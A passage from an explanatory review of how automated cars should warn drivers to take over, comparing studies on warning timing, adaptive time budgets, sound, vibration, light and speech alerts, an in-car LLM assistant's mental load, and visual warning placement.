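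Earlier requests also rely on predictions further ahead, which will more often be wrong. A blocked lane, for example, may be clear half a minute later. Drivers who repeatedly interrupt their work for unnecessary requests have good reason to take the next one less seriously.

The concern that early warnings startle people is less well supported. Abrupt steering and braking are associated with having little time to take over, and a driver with more time can recover from a fright before having to act. How startling an alert is probably depends more on how loud and sudden it is than on how early it comes. Some tension may even help. *Investigating the Influence of Takeover Request Warning Methods on Driver Tension* refers to earlier findings that adjusting the tension a warning causes can improve the driving that follows.

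### Preparing the driver first

One way to address these problems is a two-stage warning, with a first alert to get ready and a second to take over. After the first alert, the driver can finish a sentence, put down the phone and look at the traffic, and still gets an unmistakable command when it is time to take over. The 20-second warning in the previous section is an example.

The designer then has to choose both the gap between the alerts and the time budget after the second. A 7-second gap followed by a 7-second budget takes 14 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 506 meters. Two stages therefore suit events known well in advance, such as an exit or mapped roadworks, but an obstacle that appears suddenly leaves time for only one alert.

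A 2025 experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues compared different gaps between two alerts. According to the summary by Liang and colleagues in *Adaptive Time Budgets*, drivers preferred a 7-second gap, which gave them enough situation awareness and led to good performance. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to the non-driving task. This is some of the more direct evidence that a warning can come too early, though it concerns the first of two alerts rather than a single takeover request.

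*When there is no rush to take over* extends the idea to three stages (information, warning and command) for freeway exits and tests them in a simulator with 32 participants. An exit suits this design because the driver can take back control without rushing.

The first stage only helps if the driver notices it in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tried peppermint scent as an early cue, with a beep as the takeover request. An experimenter received the signal to release the scent 3 seconds before the beep. Participants reported smelling it in only two of eight such trials, and the researchers did not measure when it reached them. With 33 usable trials from 18 people, the study cannot show whether the timing helped, but it does show that the gap the driver experiences can differ from the one set in the software.

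### Budgets that adapt to the driver and the road

A fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others, so several researchers want the car to adjust it. Liang and colleagues tested how well a 7-second budget worked in different conditions. Their 57 participants rode in a simulated car at 100 km/h and had to steer around a collision ahead. Each took over nine times, once for each combination of three traffic levels and three levels of a memory task. In the harder versions of the task, they had to remember where a blue box had appeared one or two steps earlier.

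Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers felt less safe and less satisfied, wanted more time to take over, braked and steered harder, and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task also raised perceived risk and reduced the safety margin, but it did not significantly change how much time drivers wanted. People may not realize how much a demanding task has reduced their margin, so a time budget based on what they ask for could be too short.

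After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. The researchers used the answers to make a rule for how early to alert the driver. It adds 6.35 seconds to the driver's predicted takeover time if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Oddly, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds of warning, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

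The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds did, with an average error 13 percent smaller. But drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed time budget might have done as well as the rule. Participants also never experienced the adjusted budgets.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds is best for safety and comfort. But every request came 7 seconds ahead, so only drivers who responded in 1 to 2 seconds had that buffer. They may have been more alert or more skilled, or may have faced an easier situation, so giving slower drivers the same buffer might not make their maneuvers as smooth. An experiment that randomly assigned different time budgets would test whether the buffer itself makes the difference.

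Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, draw on two user studies in simulated rural and urban settings to propose a more situational rule, with longer time budgets for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings. The longer budgets are easy to accept because a busy street takes longer to understand. Shorter budgets for hazards make sense only if the driver can grasp the situation at a glance, and the evidence on takeover quality gives designers little reason to withhold time that the car has available.

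Any adaptive time budget depends on predicting takeover time before the request goes out. In their review, Liang and colleagues rate traffic conditions and the driver's physical readiness as well-tested predictors. They rate gaze-tracking cameras and wearable sensors that measure mental state as less proven. Underestimating takeover time is the dangerous error, because the driver's extra delay uses up the buffer.

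The car can also help after the driver has taken over. Sun and colleagues recorded 1,312 simulator takeovers by 41 drivers, who had 4 to 10 seconds' notice of a work zone. Their figures imply that about 350 takeovers, more than one in four, ended in a collision. Their model uses the driver's first steering and pedal inputs to estimate how uncertain, risk-averse and delayed the driver is, and updates the estimate as the takeover continues.

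In a sample of 200 of the collisions, the model predicted 89.5 percent at least half a second beforehand and 58.5 percent at least two seconds beforehand. A version that did not adapt to the driver predicted 41.5 percent at least half a second beforehand and none at least two seconds beforehand. Because the sample contained only collisions, the test did not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm during a safe takeover. If false alarms prove rare, the car could brake or steer to help a struggling driver, which would be most useful when a hazard appears too late to give the driver more time to take over.

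## Choosing between sound, vibration, light and speech

A driver who is looking at a phone, wearing headphones or talking may not notice a takeover request, however early it comes. Drivers usually start to respond faster to sound and vibration than to light, and often fastest to combinations that include vibration. Speech takes longer to deliver, but drivers can understand what is wrong without any training.

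### What each modality does well and when people miss it

Drivers can hear an alarm whichever way they are looking, but only if it stands out from the music, engine noise and conversation in the car. In *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests* (Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter, 2017), drivers responded sooner to beeps of 80.6 decibels than to lights. In *Unimodal and Multimodal Signals to Support Control Transitions in Semiautonomous Vehicles* (Salminen, Farooq and colleagues, 2019), the beeps were 68 decibels, over engine noise of up to 60 decibels, and people playing a phone game took 2.26 seconds to respond to them, compared with 1.99 seconds for a light. The quieter beeps may explain why sound was not faster than light in the second study, but with only 12 participants, the difference could easily be chance.

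Higher pitch and faster pulses generally make a sound seem more urgent. But high-pitched sounds can be harder for older people to hear, because age-related hearing loss usually starts with the high frequencies. Very abrupt sounds can startle people. *Advanced driver assistance systems* (Biondi, Strayer and colleagues, 2017) discusses a speeding alarm that slowed drivers down, apparently because it startled them.

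Vibration leaves the eyes and ears free and disturbs nobody else in the car, but the driver has to be touching the part that vibrates, and road bumps or a thick coat can hide a weak signal. People also differ in how well they feel vibration. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants had trouble feeling vibrations through the seat, and the same strength felt strong to some and weak to others.

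*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on where to put the vibration. It is a meta-analysis of response times in 19 studies of haptic takeover requests, which drivers feel. Drivers generally responded faster to haptic requests than to visual ones, particularly when they were doing something visual. They often responded faster to requests felt in the hands than to those felt through the seat, though the difference depended on the context.

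Drivers may respond faster to vibration through the hands, but this may be of little use under conditional automation, where they are likely to be holding a phone or a book. A vibrating steering wheel fits partial automation better, at least in cars that require hands on the wheel. Drivers respond more slowly to a vibrating seat, but they stay in contact with it. In *Exploring the Impact of Haptic Feedback Locations and Mid-air Haptic Technology*, 32 people reacted faster to a signal on the face than to one on the hand, but drivers may not welcome alerts on the face.

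Designers can also vary the pattern of a vibration, so that a takeover request feels different from a reminder. *Haptic Icons* took a sensible approach to choosing patterns, picking the most promising ones in an ordinary simulator and then checking them in a moving simulator that reproduced a real car's noise and shaking. According to participants' reports, some patterns improved drivers' awareness and the switch between driving modes compared with conventional sounds.

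Light is silent and can appear next to whatever it refers to, but the driver has to be looking roughly towards it. Written requests are especially easy to miss. In an experiment that Salminen and colleagues cite, drivers took 6.9 seconds on average to notice a text request, but less than 3 seconds to notice sound, vibration or a combination. A flash close to the driver's phone or tablet should do better than text on the dashboard, but when Petermeijer and colleagues put flashing lights beside the tablet people were using, some participants may have overlooked them.

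### Reading, phoning and watching a video

Multiple resource theory predicts that a beep will work less well during a phone call and a light less well during reading. Petermeijer and colleagues tested this with 101 people aged 17 to 39 in a simulated self-driving car travelling at 120 km/h. One group read newspaper articles on a tablet, another played Twenty Questions over a hands-free intercom, and the third watched a sitcom episode.

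Each participant received two takeover requests by sound, two by vibration and two by light. Every request was two pulses of 0.24 seconds, 0.1 seconds apart. The beeps had a pitch of 2,700 hertz, the vibration came from 48 motors in the seat, and the light came from three LEDs. Participants had more than 10 seconds before they reached the reason for the request, such as roadworks or a broken-down truck.

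| Measure | Light | Sound | Vibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes reached the road (reading and video groups) | 1.94 s | 1.57 s | 1.44 s |
| First slight movement of the steering wheel | 2.29 s | 1.54 s | 1.47 s |
| Steering wheel turned 2 degrees | 5.93 s | 5.29 s | 5.48 s |
| Usefulness, from −2 to 2 | −0.01 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| Satisfaction, from −2 to 2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Sound and vibration performed better than light on the first two measures. Contrary to the prediction, this pattern did not differ reliably between people who were reading, phoning or watching. Yoon and colleagues had found similar results in a smaller experiment.

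The study's conditions made the alerts less likely to clash with participants' activities, though. The beeps were loud, the researchers moved the lights to suit each activity, and participants knew that six requests were coming. An experimenter also paused the video whenever a request began, so its soundtrack stopped competing with the beeps. Real cars could also pause video on their own screens, but they may not be able to control a passenger's tablet or the driver's phone. A fainter alert might still clash with a call or a film.

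The average response to light was slow partly because a few responses were very slow. The standard deviation of the time to the first steering movement was 1.71 seconds with light, compared with 0.63 with sound and 0.49 with vibration. An occasional delay of several seconds matters more for safety than a typical delay of half a second.

The differences between modalities were no longer statistically significant by the time drivers had turned the wheel 2 degrees, the usual threshold for deliberate steering. These drivers had no reason to hurry. An alert's modality seems mainly to affect how soon drivers start to respond, and the later part of a takeover seems to depend more on the road and the time available.

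One weakness of the comparison is that three small lights may have been a weaker signal than 48 motors. But larger collections of studies also favor sound and vibration over light. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times with sound or vibration than with light alone or no request. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 articles on driving warnings of all kinds. Compared with no warning, sound shortened response times by 0.98 standard deviations and vibration by 0.77, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Light had no significant benefit. Response times were 0.74 standard deviations shorter with vibration than with light, but the confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 1.37, so the true advantage could be slight or very large.

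Whether people respond faster to vibration than to sound is much less certain. In *The comparison of auditory, tactile, and multimodal warnings* (2019), Geitner, Biondi and colleagues found that people absorbed in other tasks in an automated car responded more slowly to vibration than to sound. People missed fewer warnings when sound and vibration came together, which is a better reason for combining them than a small gain in average speed.

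### Two senses or three

Huang and Pitts compared all seven combinations of light, sound and vibration. Their 24 participants, aged 20 to 29, played a spot-the-difference game in a simulated Level 3 car traveling at 60 mph, then had to change lanes to avoid roadworks. The light was a yellow circle on the road ahead, the sound was a 400-hertz beep in a headset, and the vibration came from a belt around the waist. Before the drives, each participant adjusted the sound and vibration until they seemed as strong as the light, which makes the comparison between senses fairer than in the 101-person study.

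| Request | Takeover time | Start of lane change | Usefulness, −2 to 2 | Annoying (−2) to nice (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 1.90 s | 3.08 s | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| Sound | 2.00 s | 3.09 s | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| Vibration | 1.71 s | 2.88 s | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Light and sound | 1.81 s | 2.96 s | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Light and vibration | 1.63 s | 2.77 s | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Sound and vibration | 1.71 s | 2.80 s | 1.31 | 0.17 |
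| All three | 1.63 s | 2.75 s | 1.50 | 0.04 |

Whether a takeover request included vibration affected drivers' response time more than the number of senses it used. Drivers responded faster to vibration alone than to light and sound together. Adding vibration to light and sound shortened response time by 0.18 seconds, or about 5 meters of travel at 60 mph, but adding sound to light and vibration did not shorten it. The length of notice affected how hard drivers braked and steered after taking over, but the modality of the request had no reliable effect.

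The wider evidence for adding a third sense is also weak. Zhu and colleagues found that warnings combining sound and vibration worked better than single-sense warnings. Responses to three-sense warnings were faster than responses to two-sense warnings, but not significantly. The evidence for adding a second sense is mixed. The 2026 haptic meta-analysis concluded that combinations can improve on touch alone. Lan also analyzed 19 studies, in the 2025 thesis *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance*, but concluded that haptic requests were superior to combined ones.

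A third sense is easier to justify as a backup. Suppose a driver misses any one signal 5 percent of the time, and the misses are unrelated. The driver would then miss both of two signals once in 400 requests and all three once in 8,000. The real benefit is smaller, because a sleepy driver is likely to miss several signals at once. It is greatest when one signal fails for a reason that doesn't affect the others, such as loud music or a thick coat. Experiments with two dozen attentive students are too small to measure such rare failures, and average response times hardly reflect them. For a takeover request, which is rare and may prevent a crash, using all three senses therefore seems worthwhile even if drivers respond no faster.

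Huang and Pitts also varied the side that the light, sound and vibration came from. In half of the drives, the signals came from the side the driver should move toward, and in the other half from the side to avoid. Drivers took over in 1.75 seconds when the signal came from the side of the free lane and 1.79 seconds when it came from the other side, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clear only for light alone (1.80 against 1.99 seconds) and for sound with vibration (1.66 against 1.76 seconds). Still, 92 percent of participants preferred signals on the side they should steer toward.

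These participants knew what the direction meant before each drive. In an earlier experiment where drivers had to interpret it themselves, direction made no difference. A driver who has never read the manual might even take a buzz on the left as a warning about the left lane, and steer right when the buzz was meant to send them left. Directional requests therefore save little time and risk confusing drivers. A designer who uses them should make them point toward the safe lane and make sure drivers learn what they mean.

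### How urgency comes with annoyance

Designers can make an alert feel more urgent by engaging more senses or using faster pulses, but both changes tend to make it more annoying. In *Effects of Modality, Urgency and Situation on Responses to Multimodal Warnings* (Politis, 2016), drivers in a simulator rated signals at three levels of urgency, delivered through every combination of sound, light and vibration. Both changes raised ratings of urgency more than ratings of annoyance, so the added urgency can justify the added annoyance.

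*Multimodal urgency coding* (2012) offers a way to measure this trade. It applies Stevens's power law, a standard description of how sensations grow with physical signals, to ratings of urgency, annoyance and acceptability. For pulse rate, the law can be written as

perceived urgency = *k* × (pulse rate)^*n*

where *k* sets the scale and *n* describes how steeply urgency rises. Annoyance follows a similar curve with its own exponent. Suppose *n* is 0.6 for urgency and 0.3 for annoyance. Doubling the pulse rate would then raise urgency by 52 percent and annoyance by 23 percent. If the exponents were the other way round, the designer should look for another setting to change. Because the same equation works for sound, light and vibration, it also lets a designer match the urgency of alerts in different senses.

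Warnings that use more than one sense are not always more annoying. In simulated driving, Biondi and colleagues found that combined warnings produced faster braking and felt more urgent, but did not frustrate drivers more than warnings through one sense. Huang and Pitts's ratings suggest that the effect depends on which sense is added. Adding sound to a light lowered its average rating from 0.33 to −0.08 on the scale from annoying to nice, while adding vibration left it almost unchanged at 0.38. These are small differences on a single question, and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the seven requests. The gap was clearer in the 101-person study, where drivers rated sound and vibration about equally useful but were much more satisfied with vibration.

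A signal gentler than vibration may keep most of the benefit. *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance* compared a vibrating steering wheel with one that used air to press on the driver's hands. Adding either kind of touch to a sound improved takeovers, and air pressure made the transition smoother and less stressful.

Warnings that combine senses can also reassure drivers without making them safer. In *Investigating the effect of urgency and modality of pedestrian alert warnings* (2019), drivers had more confidence in warnings that combined sound and light than in sound alone, but they performed no better. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between modality and trust. In *How to Drive Drivers Nuts* (2017), Biondi, Gastaldi and colleagues found that combined warnings were effective when drivers had little else to deal with, but the advantage disappeared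 as their workload increased, which may be when drivers need it most.

### When the driver cannot hear

A request that uses only beeps or speech is useless to a driver who cannot hear it. Deaf people can hold driving licenses throughout the United States, and partial hearing loss is common. Chu and colleagues cite a study of 65,533 heavy-vehicle drivers in which 26.8 percent had some hearing loss.

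One experiment tested whether light and vibration could prompt drivers to take over without sound. All 40 participants, none with reported hearing loss, received takeover requests by light, seat vibration or both in a simulated Level 3 car. Half wore earplugs under noise-canceling headphones that played white noise, and the other half drove without them.

Takeover time averaged 2.13 seconds with light and vibration together, 2.50 with light alone and 2.55 with vibration alone. Reduced hearing made no significant difference to how quickly or smoothly people took over. None of the requests used sound, so this result is little evidence about the drawbacks of relying on it. The result shows that a silent request can work for people who suddenly can't hear, which makes it at least as relevant to drivers wearing noise-canceling headphones as to deaf drivers. People who have been deaf for years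 may scan the road differently, and 20 people in each group are too few to rule out a modest effect of reduced hearing.

The experiment also compared requests that gave a plain alarm, pointed to the lane the driver should take, or showed where another car was approaching. With light and vibration together, drivers reacted fastest to the plain alarm but also drove most abruptly, with an average peak acceleration of 9.1 meters per second squared, compared with 7.6 when the request showed the approaching car. A plain alarm therefore suits a sudden hazard, while a driver with more time can benefit from knowing about the traffic.

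Vibration alone was a poor way to give instructions. When a moving pattern in the seat indicated which way to steer, takeover time rose to 2.94 seconds, probably because drivers needed time to decode an unfamiliar pattern, whereas most people already know what an arrow means. Designers can use vibration to get a deaf driver's attention, but should show the instruction on a screen or the windshield.

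### What speech adds and what it costs

Drivers who can hear can understand a spoken instruction without training. "Take over, lane closed" gives the action and the reason in four words. The main drawback of speech is the time it takes. At 150 words a minute, a 12-word sentence lasts 4.8 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 173 meters. An urgent spoken request should therefore follow a beep or vibration that gets the driver's attention, start with the action and leave the explanation for later.

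The choice of word changes how urgent a request seems. Earlier research described in notes on *Speech Tactons Improve Speech Warnings for Drivers* (2014) found that "Danger" seemed more urgent than "Warning" or "Caution", and "Notice" seemed the least urgent. An urgent tone of voice raised the ratings. *Speech Tactons* paired spoken warnings with vibrations that copied the rhythm of the words.

Detailed visual and auditory warnings can help drivers understand a situation, but how drivers respond depends on their working memory and how mentally busy they already are (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the impact of in-vehicle warning information complexity on drivers*).

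Talking with an assistant demands more of a driver than listening to a short alert, and cars increasingly offer assistants built on large language models. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) measured the mental load of talking with one, Google's Gemini Live. Two of the five researchers worked for Google. The team recruited 32 people, excluded six, and had the rest drive an ordinary car on public roads in Maryland. Every 3 to 5 seconds, a device on the driver's collarbone vibrated, and the driver had to press a switch on one finger. Missed vibrations and slow presses indicated a higher mental load.

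| Activity while driving | Vibrations missed |
| --- | --- |
| Following directions on a screen | 29% |
| Hands-free phone call | 43% |
| Longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43% |
| Single question to Gemini Live | 45% |
| Doing sums while memorizing words | 52% |

Talking with the assistant was about as demanding as a phone call, and clearly more demanding than following directions. It did not become more demanding as conversations went on, at least over the first six minutes. Drivers' glances at the screen averaged 0.7 seconds or less, well below the two-second limit in American guidelines.

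Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support using such assistants safely in cars, partly because studies of everyday driving have not linked hands-free calls to more crashes. The evidence for a similar load is weaker than it appears. The vibration test separates easy tasks from hard ones well, but it can miss differences between moderately demanding ones. It also did not show a reliable difference between asking the assistant a single question and doing the memory task.

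The drivers missed about 50% more vibrations while talking than while only following directions, even though talking left their sense of touch free. Directing an alert to a sense the driver isn't using is therefore not enough if the driver's mind is busy. The miss rates do not carry over directly to automated cars, because these people were driving as well as talking, and a takeover request would be harder to ignore than a test pulse with no consequences. But a car with a voice assistant should at least stop the conversation when it issues a takeover request.

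Speaking interferes with driving more than listening does, so a one-way announcement should interfere less than a conversation. Short spoken notices are therefore reasonable for a passenger or for a driver with time to prepare. Under partial automation, the assistant should give reminders without starting a conversation.

### Matching the alert to the moment

A takeover request should use vibration, sound and light together whatever the driver is doing, because the experiments found no conflict between these signals and the driver's activity strong enough to justify leaving one out. The sense the driver is already using matters more when choosing signals for less urgent messages. Most of the experiments tested takeover requests, so the suggestions for less urgent messages rest more on multiple resource theory than on direct comparisons.

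| Urgency | Eyes busy, as in reading | Ears busy, as in a phone call | Both busy, as in a video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take over now | Strong vibration, fast beeps and a light near the page | Strong vibration, a light in view and beeps louder than the call | Strong vibration, fast beeps and a light, with the video paused |
| Get ready, or look at the road | Soft vibration, then a short spoken phrase | Soft vibration and an icon | Soft vibration, then a short phrase with the video paused |
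| No action needed soon | A short spoken phrase at a pause | An icon or a few words on a screen | A few words on the video screen at a pause |

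## Choosing what a visual warning looks like and where it appears

A light or a line of text is a poor way to make someone look up from a phone. But once a sound or vibration has made them look up, a graphic can show at a glance which of several pedestrians the car is braking for, while a spoken warning would take a whole sentence. The designer has to decide where the graphic goes, how much it contains, and how it uses words and color. A warning about a single event disappears when the event is over. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) discusses displays that instead show the car's perception and plans continuously.

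### Three ways to place a warning

A world-fixed graphic appears attached to the object it refers to, like an outline that follows a moving cyclist. It needs augmented reality, which lays computer graphics over a person's view of the real scene. A screen-fixed graphic stays in one place on a display wherever the hazard is. One example is a warning triangle on a head-up display, which projects information onto the windshield so that the driver need not look down. A pointing display shows only the hazard's direction, for instance by lighting the nearest part of a strip around the cabin, so it can indicate something outside the occupant's view.

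When Colley and colleagues sorted earlier work by these three types, 59 of the 72 entries concerned manual driving and only 13 concerned automated driving. All the publications reported some gain in trust, but none compared the three types on the same hazards. For example, one highlighted cars in fog, while another showed conflicts with cyclists in clear weather.

### Four displays for the same hazards

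Colley and colleagues designed a virtual reality experiment to fill that gap. Each of the 20 participants took five rides of about three minutes, one without a display and one with each of four displays. On every ride a child, a blind pedestrian and a dog crossed the road unexpectedly, and the warning appeared 17 meters before the car's stopping point.

- The head-up display showed a warning triangle and a short text, such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street", in an area about 20 centimeters wide.
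- The outline was a turquoise ring around the person or dog, with similar text that moved along with it.
- The light band ran below the windshield and side windows. It lit up in the direction of the hazard and flashed to signal braking, but had no text.
- The priority display colored people and vehicles yellow, orange or red according to how much importance the car gave them. The colors stayed on throughout the ride, and text appeared at the three crossings.

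| Average rating | No display | Head-up display | Light band | Outline | Priority colors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety, 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 6.21 | 5.79 | 6.19 | 5.76 |
| Trust | 3.80 | 5.44 | 5.48 | 5.69 | 5.41 |
| Mental workload, 20-point scale | 5.35 | 3.85 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 6.80 |
| Helped in understanding the car's intention, 1 to 7 | 2.10 | 6.20 | 5.35 | 6.15 | 6.10 |
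| Usability, 0 to 100 | 69.75 | 88.00 | 84.00 | 84.88 | 75.00 |
| Preference rank, 1 is best | 4.80 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 2.10 | 3.35 |

Every display raised perceived safety by at least 1.4 points and trust by at least 1.6. The largest difference between any two displays was 0.45 points for safety and 0.28 for trust, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants found the car's intention significantly harder to understand from the light band than from the other three displays. They also ranked the head-up display significantly above the light band and the priority colors, with the outline a close second.

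The workload results are less clear because the article's plot and text are inconsistent. The light band had the lowest average workload in the plot, but Colley and colleagues write that the head-up display was the least demanding, and they repeat in their discussion that it was less demanding than the light band. Their statistical test compares ranks instead of averages, which might explain part of the mismatch. The priority colors had the highest average workload, and the only significant difference in the plot involves them.

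The displays also improved people's ratings of the car's driving, even though it was identical on every ride. On a six-point scale, participants rated its control of speed at 4.05 without a display, 4.90 with the head-up display and 5.00 with the outline. They were more willing to leave the car in control during the crossings, too. Colley and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which one good impression improves people's judgment of unrelated qualities.

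Part of the change may be reasonable, since a passenger who sees "child on street" learns that the car has detected the child. But the outline also raised ratings of the steering, even though it gave no information about steering. This effect does little harm in a driverless taxi but is riskier under partial automation.

### What "hardly any difference" can mean with 20 people

The similar scores could mean that a warning's form has little effect on how safe people feel, or that the experiment was too small to detect the effect. Suppose the difference between one person's ratings of two displays has a standard deviation of one point. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 20 people, corrected for comparing all five conditions in pairs, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it averaged about 0.9 points. The largest observed difference in perceived safety was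 half that size. A very large difference between the displays is therefore unlikely, but there could still be a smaller one that matters to a designer.

The ratings were also close to the top of the scale. A plain triangle with text scored 6.21 out of 7, so a better display could not score much higher.

Another reason for caution is that participants read an explanation of each display before riding with it. They knew in advance that a flashing light band meant braking and that red marked the highest priority, so they had much less to learn than someone getting into a taxi for the first time without an explanation. The light band was the hardest display to understand even with the explanation, and would probably do worse without it.

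The instructions may have widened the gap in ratings between having a display and having none. The researchers told participants that the car tried to detect and visualize critical situations, and asked them to follow the visualizations attentively and judge them. They then announced that nothing would appear on one ride. Participants were likely to rate the empty windshield lower after hearing this, regardless of how they would have felt about it on an ordinary trip.

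The displays differed in more than placement. The light band was the only one without words, so its lower score for understanding may have come from the missing text rather than from pointing. Only the priority colors stayed on all the time, which may be why they were tiring.

### When to attach the warning to the object

*Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about placement. The paper reports three online studies that used prerecorded driving videos. In one of them, a world-fixed rather than screen-fixed display of the time to contact (the seconds until the car would reach an object) significantly improved trust, perceived safety and how easily people could detect the object.

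The two findings may be compatible because the warnings contained different information. "Child on street" identifies the hazard wherever the words appear, and the child in the virtual reality rides was easy to find. A time such as "2.1 seconds" means little until the viewer knows which object is 2.1 seconds away, and placing the number on the object saves the viewer from having to search for it.

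Tran and colleagues found some support for this explanation in another study, which compared five kinds of highlight with no highlight in five driving scenes. The best choice depended on the scene. Boxes and spotlights worked better when something partly hid the object or the scene was ambiguous. Colley and colleagues likewise expect an outline to be more useful on a street with many pedestrians.

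Alternatively, placement may have a modest effect everywhere, but 20 people were too few to reveal it. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the same text either beside the hazard or at a fixed spot, on a street with one pedestrian and on a street with ten. If the search explanation is right, placement should matter much more on the crowded street.

Until someone runs that experiment, screen-fixed text seems good enough for a single obvious hazard, and a world-fixed marker is worth the extra difficulty when the occupant would otherwise have to search for the object. Placing the marker accurately is much harder in a real car than in a video or virtual reality, where the software has the child's exact position. To draw the outline on a windshield, the car has to track both the child and the viewer's eyes. An error of one degree shifts the outline by about half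 a meter at a distance of 30 meters, which could put it around the wrong person.

### Clear weather and fog

World-fixed warnings ought to help most when the occupant can barely see the hazard. *Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) tested this with 32 people in a simulated driverless car. Each person took four rides of about three minutes through a city, two in clear weather and two in fog that limited the view to about 50 meters. In each kind of weather, one ride had a full windshield display and the other showed only basic information such as speed and route.

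The full display combined fixed panels with graphics in the scene. It outlined possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red, drew arrows on the road to show oncoming traffic, and marked where the car would stop when it had to brake hard. During each ride, the researchers paused the simulation, blacked out the screens and asked questions such as why the car had just slowed down.

| Measure | Clear, basic | Clear, full | Fog, basic | Fog, full |
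| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the questions | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Felt safe, 1 to 7 | 4.44 | 5.69 | 3.94 | 5.53 |
| Trusted the car, 1 to 7 | 4.62 | 5.53 | 4.12 | 5.38 |
| Felt stressed, 1 to 7 | 4.16 | 3.22 | 4.59 | 3.19 |

The full display improved all four measures in both kinds of weather. Participants' situation awareness rose by 26 percentage points in fog and 20 in clear weather, but the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance.

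When participants rated their own awareness on a 19-point scale, fog lowered the rating by 2.41 points with the basic display and by only 0.38 with the full one, a significant difference. They felt that the full display almost cancelled out the effect of the fog, but their answers to the questions gave only weak evidence that it reduced this effect.

With the basic display, people who felt more aware also tended to score somewhat higher on the questions (a correlation of .38). With the full display, Lindemann and colleagues found no significant relationship between overall self-ratings and scores. A group of 32 is too small to show that the display caused this difference. Still, designers should not treat people's self-ratings as proof that they know what is going on.

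The scoring may also have exaggerated the display's benefit. Participants earned points for marking real threats and lost none for marking harmless objects, so a display that encouraged them to mark more objects would have raised their scores. The full display had more than a dozen elements, and the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The study also assumed a highly reliable car, but fog hampers real cameras too, so some outlines could be missing when people rely on them most.

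### How much detail to show in a takeover request

Drivers who have to take over need to understand the road quickly, which seems to favour showing them more information. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) tested four levels of detail online with 225 people. Each person watched a one-minute video of an automated ride on a highway. In eight of the nine groups, a takeover request with a warning sound began 11 seconds before the video ended, as the car approached roadworks. Four of these groups also heard spoken information. The ninth group received no request.

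Afterwards, participants answered four questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what color the vehicle ahead was. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| What the request showed | Without speech | With speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the driver must take over, and a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| The reason as well | 1.16 | 1.20 |
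| Distance, speed limit and nearby vehicles | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Highlights on objects in the scene | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No request | 1.72 | Not tested |

The apparent benefit of more detail may come mostly from one question, about the speed limit. Without speech, 2 of the 25 people who saw only the reason knew the speed limit, compared with 16 of the 25 who saw the distance, speed limit and nearby vehicles. This difference of 0.56 correct answers per person equals the difference between the two groups' total scores, so the groups did equally well on the other three questions combined. The more detailed display had told people the speed limit, and they remembered it, but they noticed no more of the rest of the scene.

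Designers should therefore show the facts the driver needs, and not expect a richer display to improve awareness in general. Before a lane closure, the driver needs to know which lane is free and whether another car is in it, but does not yet need to know how many workers are on the site.

People's opinions again poorly reflected what they had noticed. The groups that received a request rated the warning's sufficiency between 3.64 and 4.28 on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between the eight kinds of request. The group that received no request rated it 2.36, yet answered as many questions correctly as the groups with the most detailed silent displays.

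Colley and colleagues conclude that adding speech to a takeover display reduced what people took in, but their figures hardly support this. Averaging the figures in their table gives 1.44 correct answers without speech and 1.39 with it, and the only significant effect they report on this measure is that of detail. The time long speech takes is a better argument against it. At an ordinary speaking pace, the most detailed spoken message, at 16 words, would take more than half of the 11 seconds available.

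Participants in this experiment did not have to steer, so it cannot show which request leads to the best takeover quality. In an earlier study that Colley and colleagues describe, drivers who received the alert "Fog" took longer to take over but felt more comfortable. A short reason is therefore worth giving when there is time.

### Where a light band is useful

A light band can be visible from the corner of the eye. It needs no augmented reality, so it is one of the easier displays to build. Besides pointing to a hazard, it can show what the car is about to do. Löcken and colleagues tested a simulated strip with 18 people. It showed conflicts with a pedestrian, a cyclist and another car in red, and one version also showed the automated car's planned path in gray. People trusted the car more when the strip showed both conflicts and path than when there was no strip, but adding the path to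 the conflicts made almost no difference.

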